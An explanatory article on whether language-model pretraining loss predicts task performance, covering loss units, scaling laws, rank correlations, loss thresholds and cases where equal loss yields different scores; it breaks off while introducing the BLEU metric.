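# Does training loss predict task performance across model sizes, and what can a rank correlation over a few models show?

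## What does it mean for loss to predict performance?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually follow. Training lowers a single quantity, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts those tokens. Most people care more about whether a model can answer exam questions, write working code or find security flaws in a server, which researchers measure separately by giving it tasks and scoring the results. How well loss predicts those scores is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from comparing a handful of models of different sizes.

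### Loss and its units

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives 0, so lower is better. The loss on a whole text is the average over its tokens. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three tokens in a row, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats, and the average is 1.39. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this measure, averaged over stretches of 1,024 tokens, and most later work on the subject builds on that paper.

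Some authors report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is e^1.39, or 4, so the model's uncertainty is on average the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Ranking models by perplexity always gives the same order as ranking them by loss.

Loss per token is not comparable between models whose tokenizers split text differently, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions on the same text. The usual remedy is to measure loss in bits per byte, which is the total loss in nats divided by the text's length in bytes and by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. For example, a loss of 1.39 nats per token is 2 bits per token, or 0.5 bits per byte if the tokens average four bytes each. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for measuring how well models fit many kinds of text, uses this unit whenever vocabularies have to differ. Bits per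 byte also allows comparisons between different developers' models. On the web-crawl part of the Pile, a public text collection, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.667 bits per byte for DeepMind's Chinchilla, 0.691 for its older and larger Gopher, and 0.669 for AI21's Jurassic-1.

Bits per byte can favor some tokenizers over others, though people often assume it is neutral. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored models that spread their probability evenly over all tokens. These models are untrained, so a neutral measure should score them equally, but on English web text, those with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. A bigger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more nats per token, and the two effects don't cancel. The problem disappears when all the models share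 one tokenizer.

It also matters which text the loss is measured on. Training loss is measured on the text the model learns from, and validation loss on text the developers held back. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, held back 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. The distinction matters little when a model sees each piece of text only once, because every batch is still new to the model when its loss is computed. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore use a smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text. Once the data repeat, a model can lower its training loss by memorizing. Training losses also can't be compared between models trained on different collections, because they are measured on different texts, so Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, insist on a common validation text.

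Developers usually train a model in stages, beginning with pretraining, a long stage on general text. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later stage on narrower material, such as questions paired with good answers, and has its own training and validation losses. A downstream task is any task on which researchers score the trained model. Two common ones are MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems. Researchers can also compute a task loss from the probability the model gives to the correct answers. This loss can behave quite differently from the loss on general text.

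### Families and scaling laws

Most studies of loss and performance look at a model family, a group of models of several sizes that one developer built with the same data and design. In Llama 2, a typical family, Meta trained both the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions on 2 trillion tokens. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) lists their MMLU scores as 43.8% and 69.8%.

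A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that gives loss (or sometimes a task score) as a function of model size, data or compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In the simplest law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, each doubling of the parameter count multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided that data and training time are not the bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a fuller version to more than 400 models:

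L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the level the loss approaches as N and D grow without limit. It is above zero because even the best possible model could not guess every next word.

The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 nats for Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) and 1.94 for Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens). The difference is only 0.05 nats, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 percentage points higher on MMLU. Most of either model's loss is irreducible, so a small change in the total can be a large change in the part that training can still affect. The formula doesn't give the corresponding change in score, and its constants may not hold elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,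 treats scaling laws as local empirical models, not theorems.

### Why people want the link

Measuring loss is cheap because the model reads a fixed text once and nobody has to grade anything. Scoring a model on tasks can cost far more, especially when it has to work through many steps with tools. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair problems, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and one pass over a related benchmark with images cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on earth systems, puts the cost of a single evaluation at $3,272 for Claude Fable 5 and $44 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper model. A developer comparing dozens of variants has to pay for an evaluation of each one. Many small models also score no better than chance on hard tasks, so a developer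 can't use those scores to choose between them.

Loss is also less noisy than accuracy. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the same 1-billion-parameter model with different random seeds, and its accuracy on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some training sets. In *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), the loss of a much smaller model had a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.0061 bits per byte. These figures are in different units, so they don't settle much by themselves. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairer comparison. It divides the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of training. For an average over 30 benchmarks, this ratio was 10.0 with the usual scores, such as accuracy, and 31.5 with bits per byte on the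 correct answers. The latter is task loss, not general loss, but the ratio improved for a reason that applies to both. A small change in a model's probabilities changes either loss only slightly, but it can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Developers also want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also forecast the pass rate on a subset of HumanEval from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute, and registered its HumanEval predictions before training ended. It gave safety as one reason, since an idea of a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about alignment and deployment. Money is presumably another, because developers can't repeat a training run of this size several times and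 keep the best model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta extrapolated from runs of up to 10^22 operations to a budget of 3.8 × 10^25, which pointed to a model of 402 billion parameters.

New models are still surprising despite forecasts of this kind. How and why models gain new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to the second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

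### Ranking, mapping and extrapolation

"Loss predicts performance" can mean at least three things, and authors often slide from one to another.

Ranking is the claim that, of any two models, the one with the lower loss also does better on the task. That is all someone needs to choose between two finished models, but even this claim can fail badly. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on web text and compared the order with scores on six hard benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match.

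Mapping is the claim that one curve turns loss into a task score, whichever model the loss belongs to. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, proposed such a curve for the average error rate over a set of tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL)

where L is the validation loss and the researchers fit ε, k and γ to data. As the loss falls, so does the error. They fitted it separately for each training collection. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs of several sizes, with several ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve when the authors plotted mean accuracy on five tasks against validation loss. A mapping that always rises as loss falls brings a correct ranking with it. The reverse does not hold, because a correct order leaves open how many points of accuracy a given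 drop in loss is worth.

Extrapolation is the claim that a curve fitted on small models still holds for larger ones. Forecasters usually need two curves, one that predicts loss from compute and one that predicts score from loss. Gadre and colleagues combined the two and predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model over 17 tasks to within 1 percentage point, from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. The loss curve took about 100 GPU hours to fit and the error curve about 1,000, because its data points had to include a larger model. Meta's forecast for Llama 3 also used two curves, one that predicted task loss from compute and an S-shaped one that predicted accuracy from task loss.

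Either curve can produce bad forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues on larger runs than those used to fit it, and the formula's loss predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the two sets of runs grew. The curve from loss to score is even less reliable for single tasks. Lourie and colleagues found that performance on many tasks does not improve smoothly.

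Four invented models show how ranking can succeed where extrapolation fails. The task is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing earns 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Loss (nats) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 3.2 | 26% |
| B | 300 million | 2.9 | 28% |
| C | 1 billion | 2.6 | 30% |
| D | 3 billion | 2.3 | 55% |

The order is perfect: every model with a lower loss has a higher score. Suppose a developer has trained only A, B and C. Each 0.3-nat drop in loss came with a 2-point gain, so a straight line through the three predicts 32% for D. D actually scores 55%, so the forecast is 23 points too low. Once D's score is known, the developer can fit a curve through all four points and call it a mapping, but could not have told from A, B and C where it would bend. The ranking would still be perfect if D had scored 31% or 90%.

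A forecast can also be close to the real scores and still put the models in the wrong order. If two models score 60% and 61%, and the forecast is 61% and 60%, each prediction is off by only one point but the order is wrong. This is why Magnusson and colleagues, and later Heineman and colleagues, measure prediction error and decision accuracy separately. Prediction error is the distance between the forecast score and the real one. Decision accuracy is the share of model pairs that a proxy, here the loss, puts in the right order.

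### Reading the correlations

Three correlation coefficients are common in this literature, and all range from −1 to 1. Pearson r measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman ρ is Pearson r computed on ranks instead of values. Kendall τ is the share of model pairs that two measures order the same way, minus the share that they order oppositely. For the four models above, ρ and τ are both −1, but r is −0.84 because D lies far from the line.

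The negative correlations here are in the right direction, because models with lower loss should have higher scores if loss is a useful proxy. Some authors flip the sign of the loss first, so that higher is better for both. Patel and colleagues do this, so their correlation of 0.36 is weak but in the right direction. The same flip is necessary before converting τ to decision accuracy, which equals (τ + 1)/2 when there are no ties. Without it, the perfect ordering of A to D would give a decision accuracy of zero.

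## Do models with lower pretraining loss do better on tasks?

Models with lower pretraining loss generally do better on tasks, provided they were trained on the same data. The clearest evidence comes from training models of different sizes and comparing them at the same loss, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

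### Different sizes at the same loss

Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. In three long runs, models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters were each trained on 3 trillion tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on six English tasks and six Chinese counterparts. The English tasks were TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), HellaSwag (picking the likeliest continuation of a described event), RACE (reading comprehension), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), GSM8K (math word problems) and MMLU.

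They then plotted each checkpoint's score against its training loss, which ranged from roughly 2.75 down to 1.75 nats. On every task, the three models followed the same curve. When the scores were plotted against compute instead, the models followed different curves on most tasks.

It isn't obvious that pretraining loss should predict task scores. The probability a model assigns to a correct answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on the tokens of that answer. Pretraining loss is instead an average over all the tokens in all the documents, and exam answers are a tiny part of those. Here the average covered text in two languages, and it still tracked scores in both.

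Comparing models of different sizes at the same loss gives stronger evidence than a correlation across sizes. In an ordinary model family, the bigger models have used more compute and also have lower loss, so if they score higher, the scores correlate with size, compute and loss. The correlation would look the same if size raised the scores and loss were only a side effect. To separate size from loss, researchers need a small model and a large one with the same loss, which they can get by training the small one for longer. For example, the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts 2.13 nats both for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and for a 6-billion-parameter model trained on about 315 billion. If size helped with tasks in some way that loss doesn't capture, the larger model in such a pair would score higher, but Du and colleagues saw no such gap in their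 plots.

The plots are more informative than the correlation coefficients. Over all the checkpoints, Spearman ρ between loss and score was −0.996 on both TriviaQA and HellaSwag, and Pearson r was −0.994. The researchers take the Pearson figures as a sign that the models share a curve, but coefficients this strong can occur even when models of different sizes score differently at the same loss. Suppose scores rise linearly by 70 points as loss falls by 1 nat, and one model always scores 5 points more than another at the same loss. Pooling evenly spaced checkpoints from both models still gives an r of −0.99. The checkpoints also come from only three training runs. Repeating the runs would have cost too much, so the researchers could not measure how much the curves vary by chance.

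A checkpoint is also an unfinished model. During a run, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and a model reaches its best loss for a given amount of text only after the rate has come down. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models to completion, at six sizes from 300 million to 6 billion parameters and on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. These models had losses of roughly 2.2 to 2.6 nats, and they too fell largely on shared curves.

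The researchers also checked two model families from other developers. For Meta's LLaMA, with four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, they read losses and scores on six tasks off published graphs. Most of the points fell on one curve, but during about the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. Smoothing in the published graphs might explain this, but Meta had not released the checkpoints needed to find out. In Pythia, whose checkpoints are public, four models from 1.4 billion to 12 billion parameters followed the same curve on all six tasks tested. Each family has its own curve because losses measured with different tokenizers on different text aren't comparable. The training data stayed the same within each family, and models trained on different data can score differently at the same loss.

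### Loss thresholds

Scores improved from the start of training on eight of the twelve tasks. On the other four, MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2 nats, regardless of model size. Du and colleagues suspect that these four behave differently because they are harder. RACE, which improved from the start, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, but it supplies the article that the questions are about.

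They went on to define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If 0 stands for the score of random guessing, then:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold and f is a function that rises as the loss L falls. Earlier definitions used model size, and one advantage of loss is that the size at which an ability appears depends on how much text the model has read. Under the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained on 500 billion tokens needs about 1.8 billion parameters to get down to 2.2 nats. With 3 trillion tokens, about 0.8 billion parameters are enough. (These sizes are only illustrative, because the constants come from other data.)

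Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in 2023 that sudden gains like these come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart, with two measures that change gradually, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. Both measures still showed a threshold. The Brier score improved earlier in training, but it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of the four options a probability of 0.25 on every question.

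The threshold seriously limits the use of loss for choosing between models, because lowering loss doesn't improve the score until loss reaches it. On MMLU, ρ over the checkpoints was only −0.804, presumably because scores at losses above 2.2 nats were in no particular order. The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on the four hard tasks, so a developer who had only those models could easily have concluded that loss is unrelated to performance on exam questions. The developer also couldn't have looked up the threshold in advance, because the figure of 2.2 nats applies only to one tokenizer and one body of text. It is unclear why four tasks in two languages share the same threshold.

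### From loss to average error

Du and colleagues drew curves but did not fit an equation to them. Gadre and colleagues fitted one, using the average error over many tasks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public collections of web text (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb). They also varied the number of training tokens per parameter from 5 to 640, because developers often train small models, which take less compute to run, for much longer than is efficient. To compare all the models, they measured loss on the same held-out part of C4.

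Their formula, Err(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL), becomes a power law when written in terms of perplexity, P = e^L. Since e^(−γL) = (e^L)^(−γ) = P^(−γ), the formula is the same as:

Err = ε − k · P^(−γ)

The constant ε is the error that a very bad model approaches, and k · P^(−γ) is how far a given model has got below it. Dividing the perplexity by some factor always multiplies that distance by the same amount. The following example uses invented constants, ε = 0.9, k = 1.5 and γ = 0.5:

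| Loss (nats) | Perplexity | Distance below ε | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 100 | 0.15 | 75% |
| 3.22 | 25 | 0.30 | 60% |
| 1.83 | 6.25 | 0.60 | 30% |

From each row to the next, loss falls by 1.39 nats, perplexity falls to a quarter, and the distance doubles. The first step removes 15 points of error and the second removes 30. A given drop in loss therefore reduces error more when the loss is already low. A drop of 0.1 nats removes about 1.5 points at a loss of 3.22 and about 3 points at 1.83. The error also has a lower limit, because loss can't go below its irreducible level. If that level were 1.69 nats, no model in the example could have an error below about 26%.

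To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues fitted it to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and then forecast the average error over 17 tasks for two models that took more compute to train. Both were trained on RedPajama. The forecast was off by 0.05% of the true error for a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion tokens, and by 3.6% of the true error for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens.

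Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. The next table gives their relative error for 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on each of the three collections. ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA are sets of science questions, and in LAMBADA the model must predict the last word of a passage.

| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
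| C4 | 0.14% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% | 79.58% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% | 25.73% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% | 81.96% |

The HellaSwag forecast was off by about 80% on two of the three collections, while the forecast of the average across tasks was never off by more than 3%. Presumably many of the errors on single tasks cancelled out.

The forecasts of the average are impressive, but I would not read much into the 0.05%.

 

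The same method missed by 2.94% on RefinedWeb, so some of its precision on RedPajama is luck. It also depended heavily on one 1.4-billion-parameter model that took a lot of compute to train. Without that model in the fit, the error on RedPajama grew from 0.05% to 10.64%.

The choice of tasks also helped. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. This rule excluded MMLU, where small models can only guess. A formula without a threshold suits the remaining tasks. They report that the result for the average still holds when tasks near chance are added. The uneven tasks that Lourie and colleagues found came from the full set of 46.

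### Repeated and paraphrased text

The models in both of these studies trained on most of their text only once. Fresh text is now running short, so developers repeat what they have or get another model to paraphrase it. The same loss might go with different task performance in a model trained that way. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, from July 2026, tested this with models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. The models trained on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and many also trained on repeats of the same documents (up to 64 passes) or on paraphrases of them (up to 16 per document).

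All the runs fell on the single curve described earlier, which plots mean accuracy on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, RACE and SQuAD (another reading test) against validation loss in bits per byte. The authors call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for performance, meaning that once you know the loss, knowing the model's size and how it was trained doesn't help you predict its performance. This extends Du and colleagues' finding to models that differ in how they used their data as well as in size.

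Each task also had its own steadily rising curve. This is compatible with the poor single-task forecasts of Gadre and colleagues, because drawing a curve through finished runs is easier than predicting where it goes next. But the models were small. The study's scaling law, fitted to 356 runs, gives a loss of about 2.5 nats for the largest model after one pass over 30 billion tokens, and most of the runs would have had higher losses. Accuracy on GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval was still close to chance, so the authors measured task loss on these instead. Task loss also followed a single curve, but that doesn't establish that the models with lower loss could solve more problems.

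When training text repeats, the comparison has to use validation loss. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on repeated passes over the same 1 billion tokens, with different batch sizes (the number of text sequences used for each parameter update). Late in training, the model with batches of 16 had a lower training loss than the one with batches of 64 but a higher validation loss, because it was overfitting. Min also found a training recipe better suited to repetition, which lowered both validation loss and task loss on HellaSwag at all three sizes tested, from 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

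### Small differences in loss

Lower loss tends to go with better results after fine-tuning too, though *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports exceptions. It is harder to say how small a difference in loss still matters. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of one 150-million-parameter model, all trained for many passes over the same 75 million tokens. One was a plain baseline, and the other seven used different combinations of three methods to delay overfitting: replacing some input tokens at random, reading some of the text backwards, and predicting tokens further ahead than the next one.

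Validation loss ranged from 3.792 to 4.000 nats, and mean accuracy on five tasks ranged from 41.0% to 43.3%. The baseline had the highest loss and the lowest accuracy, which Chen and colleagues take as confirmation that lower loss brings better performance overall. Loss and accuracy were much less closely related among the other seven versions. The version with the lowest loss had the second-highest accuracy, and the most accurate version had only the fourth-lowest loss. Across all 28 pairs of versions, the one with lower loss was more accurate in 19 pairs and less accurate in 7, and the two were equally accurate in 2. Without the baseline, those counts are 12, 7 and 2.

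These results are weak evidence in either direction, because the models could barely do the tasks. Random guessing would score about 40% on average, and even the best version scored only about 3 points above that. One of the five tasks, COPA, has just 100 questions, so each model's COPA score has a standard error of about 5 points, and an error of that size moves the five-task mean by 1 point. Without COPA, the baseline would not be last, because on the other four tasks it did better on average than the version that combined random replacement with predicting further ahead.

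## When do models with the same loss perform differently?

Models with the same loss can perform quite differently if they were trained on different text. Training method, architecture and the nature of the task can also lead to different performance at the same loss, though some of the evidence comes from small or artificial experiments.

### Different training data

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of training at a time and checked whether a given loss still corresponded to the same task performance. They trained models with around 420 million parameters, added public models from other developers, and analyzed more than 6,000 checkpoints. They measured performance by task loss, not accuracy.

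The next table shows four of their models after training on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models, which can use every earlier token directly. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for educational content, and C4 is a more general set. Validation loss is averaged over five text collections, and task loss over five tasks, including the two shown.

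| Model | Training data | Validation loss | Task loss | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

Two models can reach the same average loss while being good at predicting different kinds of text. The two Llama models have the same size and validation loss, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of the difference comes from MMLU, presumably because exam questions resemble educational pages more than ordinary web text. The C4 model is slightly better on HellaSwag.

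Swapping Llama for Mamba made much less difference. Across six pairs trained on the same data, average task loss differed by at most 0.18, but that is enough to change a ranking when validation losses are close. Four of the six pairs had different validation losses, and in three of those the model with the lower validation loss had the higher task loss.

### Loss-to-loss curves

To compare whole training setups instead of single pairs, researchers plot a model's loss on one text against its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models on six collections, some all code and others with almost none. They found that such curves follow a shifted power law:

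L_task ≈ K · (L − E)^κ + E_task

L is the loss on the training collection and E is its irreducible level. E_task is the task loss that a model would approach with unlimited size and unlimited data of the same kind. The researchers estimate E and E_task from ordinary scaling laws, then fit K and κ. The curve is "shifted" because the power law applies to the loss above the irreducible level, not to the whole loss.

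The exponent κ determines whether task loss falls faster or more slowly as general loss improves. Suppose E is 1.7, K is 1, and general loss falls from 2.7 to 2.3 and then to 1.9. If κ is 1.5, task loss falls by 0.54 in the first step and 0.38 in the second. If κ is 0.5, it falls by 0.23 and then 0.33. Brandfonbrener and colleagues often found κ below 1 on question-answering tasks, so later drops in general loss reduced task loss more than equal drops earlier on. They suggest that these tasks resemble rare parts of the training text, which models learn late.

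Code showed the opposite pattern, with models trained on web text containing little code improving less and less on code as their general loss fell. The fitted curves level off at a loss, E_task, well above what a model trained on code can reach. More training on the same text would not close that gap, because the choice of training data determines E_task.

The curves extrapolated well to models with 3.3 billion parameters, which took 20 times as much compute to train as the largest runs used to fit the curves. But each curve applies to only one training dataset, so a developer who changes the data needs a new curve, or at least a few runs on the new data to adjust the old one.

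Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the same formula to test what shifts the curve. Changing the training dataset shifted it substantially, and even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted it slightly. Model size, learning rate, weight decay (a pull on the parameters toward zero) and the amount of text the model reads at once had almost no effect. Changing the tokenizer had a small effect once they measured loss in bits per byte. One group of public models was noticeably off the curve. Those models use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them, which might explain the difference, but nobody has tested this.

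A model can follow its curve and still fail the task. For example, Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat random guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions.

### Different training methods

Even models with the same data, architecture and loss can perform differently on tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed this with artificial text. They generated sentences from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. They trained models to fill in hidden tokens until the loss was close to that minimum. The tasks were to identify grammatical categories at particular positions in a sentence's structure. They scored each model with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the frozen model's internal representations.

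| Model | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Loss depends only on a model's output probabilities. Many different internal representations of a sentence can produce the same probabilities, so models with the same loss can score differently on a probe, which uses those representations. The adversarial method deliberately damages task performance while keeping loss the same. The lookup table is a hypothetical model whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities, and it has the best possible loss but the worst task scores.

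Liu and colleagues also found that models kept improving on the tasks when training continued after loss had stopped falling. Larger models beat smaller ones at almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points on three kinds of artificial text. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found no advantage for larger models at the same loss. The results probably differ because the models trained on artificial text had almost reached the lowest possible loss, so their loss could no longer reflect further improvement. Models trained on real text are much further from that limit.

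Their explanation for the differences is flatness. A trained model sits at a minimum of the loss, and the minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Liu and colleagues measure this by the trace of the Hessian, Tr(H), which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. If you add independent random noise with variance σ² to every parameter, the loss rises on average by about:

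½ · σ² · Tr(H)

On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the adversarial model had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same noise would therefore raise the adversarial model's loss about 2.4 times as much.

Training tends to find flat minima because each step uses only a small sample of text. Even a perfect model can't predict every token, so each sample still pushes the parameters in some direction. These pushes are strongest where the loss curves most steeply. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a simple training algorithm with a very small learning rate, the pushes add up to a slow drift along the set of minima toward flatter ones, which have a lower trace. A larger network can represent everything a smaller one can, so its flattest minimum should be at least as flat as the smaller one's. In their grammar experiment,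 the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew beyond 9 million parameters, and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

To explain why a flat minimum should help with tasks, Liu and colleagues use a toy language of balanced brackets, in which a model has to fill in one missing bracket. It can do this with two neurons that track the difference between the numbers of opening and closing brackets, or with many random features whose contributions partly cancel out. Both solutions predict the missing bracket perfectly, but the cancellation makes the second one sharper, and only the first computes the difference that the downstream task requires. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution transfers in this case, but they have no such proof for ordinary language.

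The adversarial result shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training choices cause a gap. The learning rates and schedules that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried didn't cause one. They mention an exception from 2024. Saunshi and colleagues changed how perplexity translated into accuracy by gradually adding layers to a model during training, starting the new layers from copies of old ones.

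### Different architectures

The evidence on architecture is more mixed than the comparison of Llama and Mamba suggests. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, 2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes on C4, with the same tokenizer and number of steps. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of language-understanding tasks, including SuperGLUE, a set of reading and reasoning problems.

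Their results let us compare architectures at the same loss. The last column of the next table gives the score of a standard transformer at that loss. Where no transformer had exactly that loss, the score is a straight-line estimate from the two transformers nearest in loss.

| Architecture | Loss (nats) | SuperGLUE | Transformer at that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel | 1.61 | 68.0 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 1.75 | 64.1 | 74.0 |
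| Switch | 1.56 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| Universal | 1.67 | 73.4 | 76.5 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.56 | 79.7 | 79.6 |

The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the layers, scored 10 points below a standard transformer with the same loss. So did the convolutional model, which combines only tokens that are near each other. Tay and colleagues point out that SuperGLUE tasks generally require a model to relate separate pieces of text, which convolutions do badly. Predicting a missing word often depends on nearby words, so this weakness affects loss less. The mixture of softmaxes changes only the last step, where the model computes its probabilities, and it scored as well as a standard transformer with the same loss.

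The Switch Transformer is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only one of several subnetworks, so each token leaves most of its parameters unused. The Universal Transformer is a looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly. Their gaps are smaller, and individual runs can be off by several points. For example, one transformer variant scored slightly worse at a loss of 1.56 nats than a smaller version did at 1.71. Switch still trailed at all five sizes, by roughly 2 to 4 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The Universal Transformer was clearly behind only at its largest size, so the results don't show much about looped models.

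Shape can matter within the standard design too. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) compared a very wide transformer with 12 layers to a narrower one with 32. The wide model had better pretraining perplexity but scored 76.5 on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, against 79.9 for the deeper one. They accept that loss ranks models correctly when their sizes differ widely, since a tiny model won't beat a huge one, but argue that developers usually choose between models of similar size, where loss is a worse guide.

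Llama, GPT and Mamba all share a curve, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue from this that other architectures are unlikely to behave very differently. That seems too strong given the Funnel and convolution results. The two sets of findings are compatible, because Tay and colleagues measured accuracy after fine-tuning, while Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss without it. But Llama, GPT and Mamba are neither sparse nor looped. Many large models now are sparse, so it would be risky to assume that their loss relates to performance in the same way.

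### Tasks that don't match the training

Loss can mislead even when researchers measure it on the task itself. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on English, French, German or Romanian text, or on mixtures of two languages. They fine-tuned checkpoints to translate from English and measured both the loss on human translations and BLEU, a score for the model's own translations:

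BLEU = brevity penalty · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the model's translation that also appear in the human one, p₂ is the same share for pairs of words, and so on up to sequences of four words. The brevity penalty lowers the score of translations that are too short.

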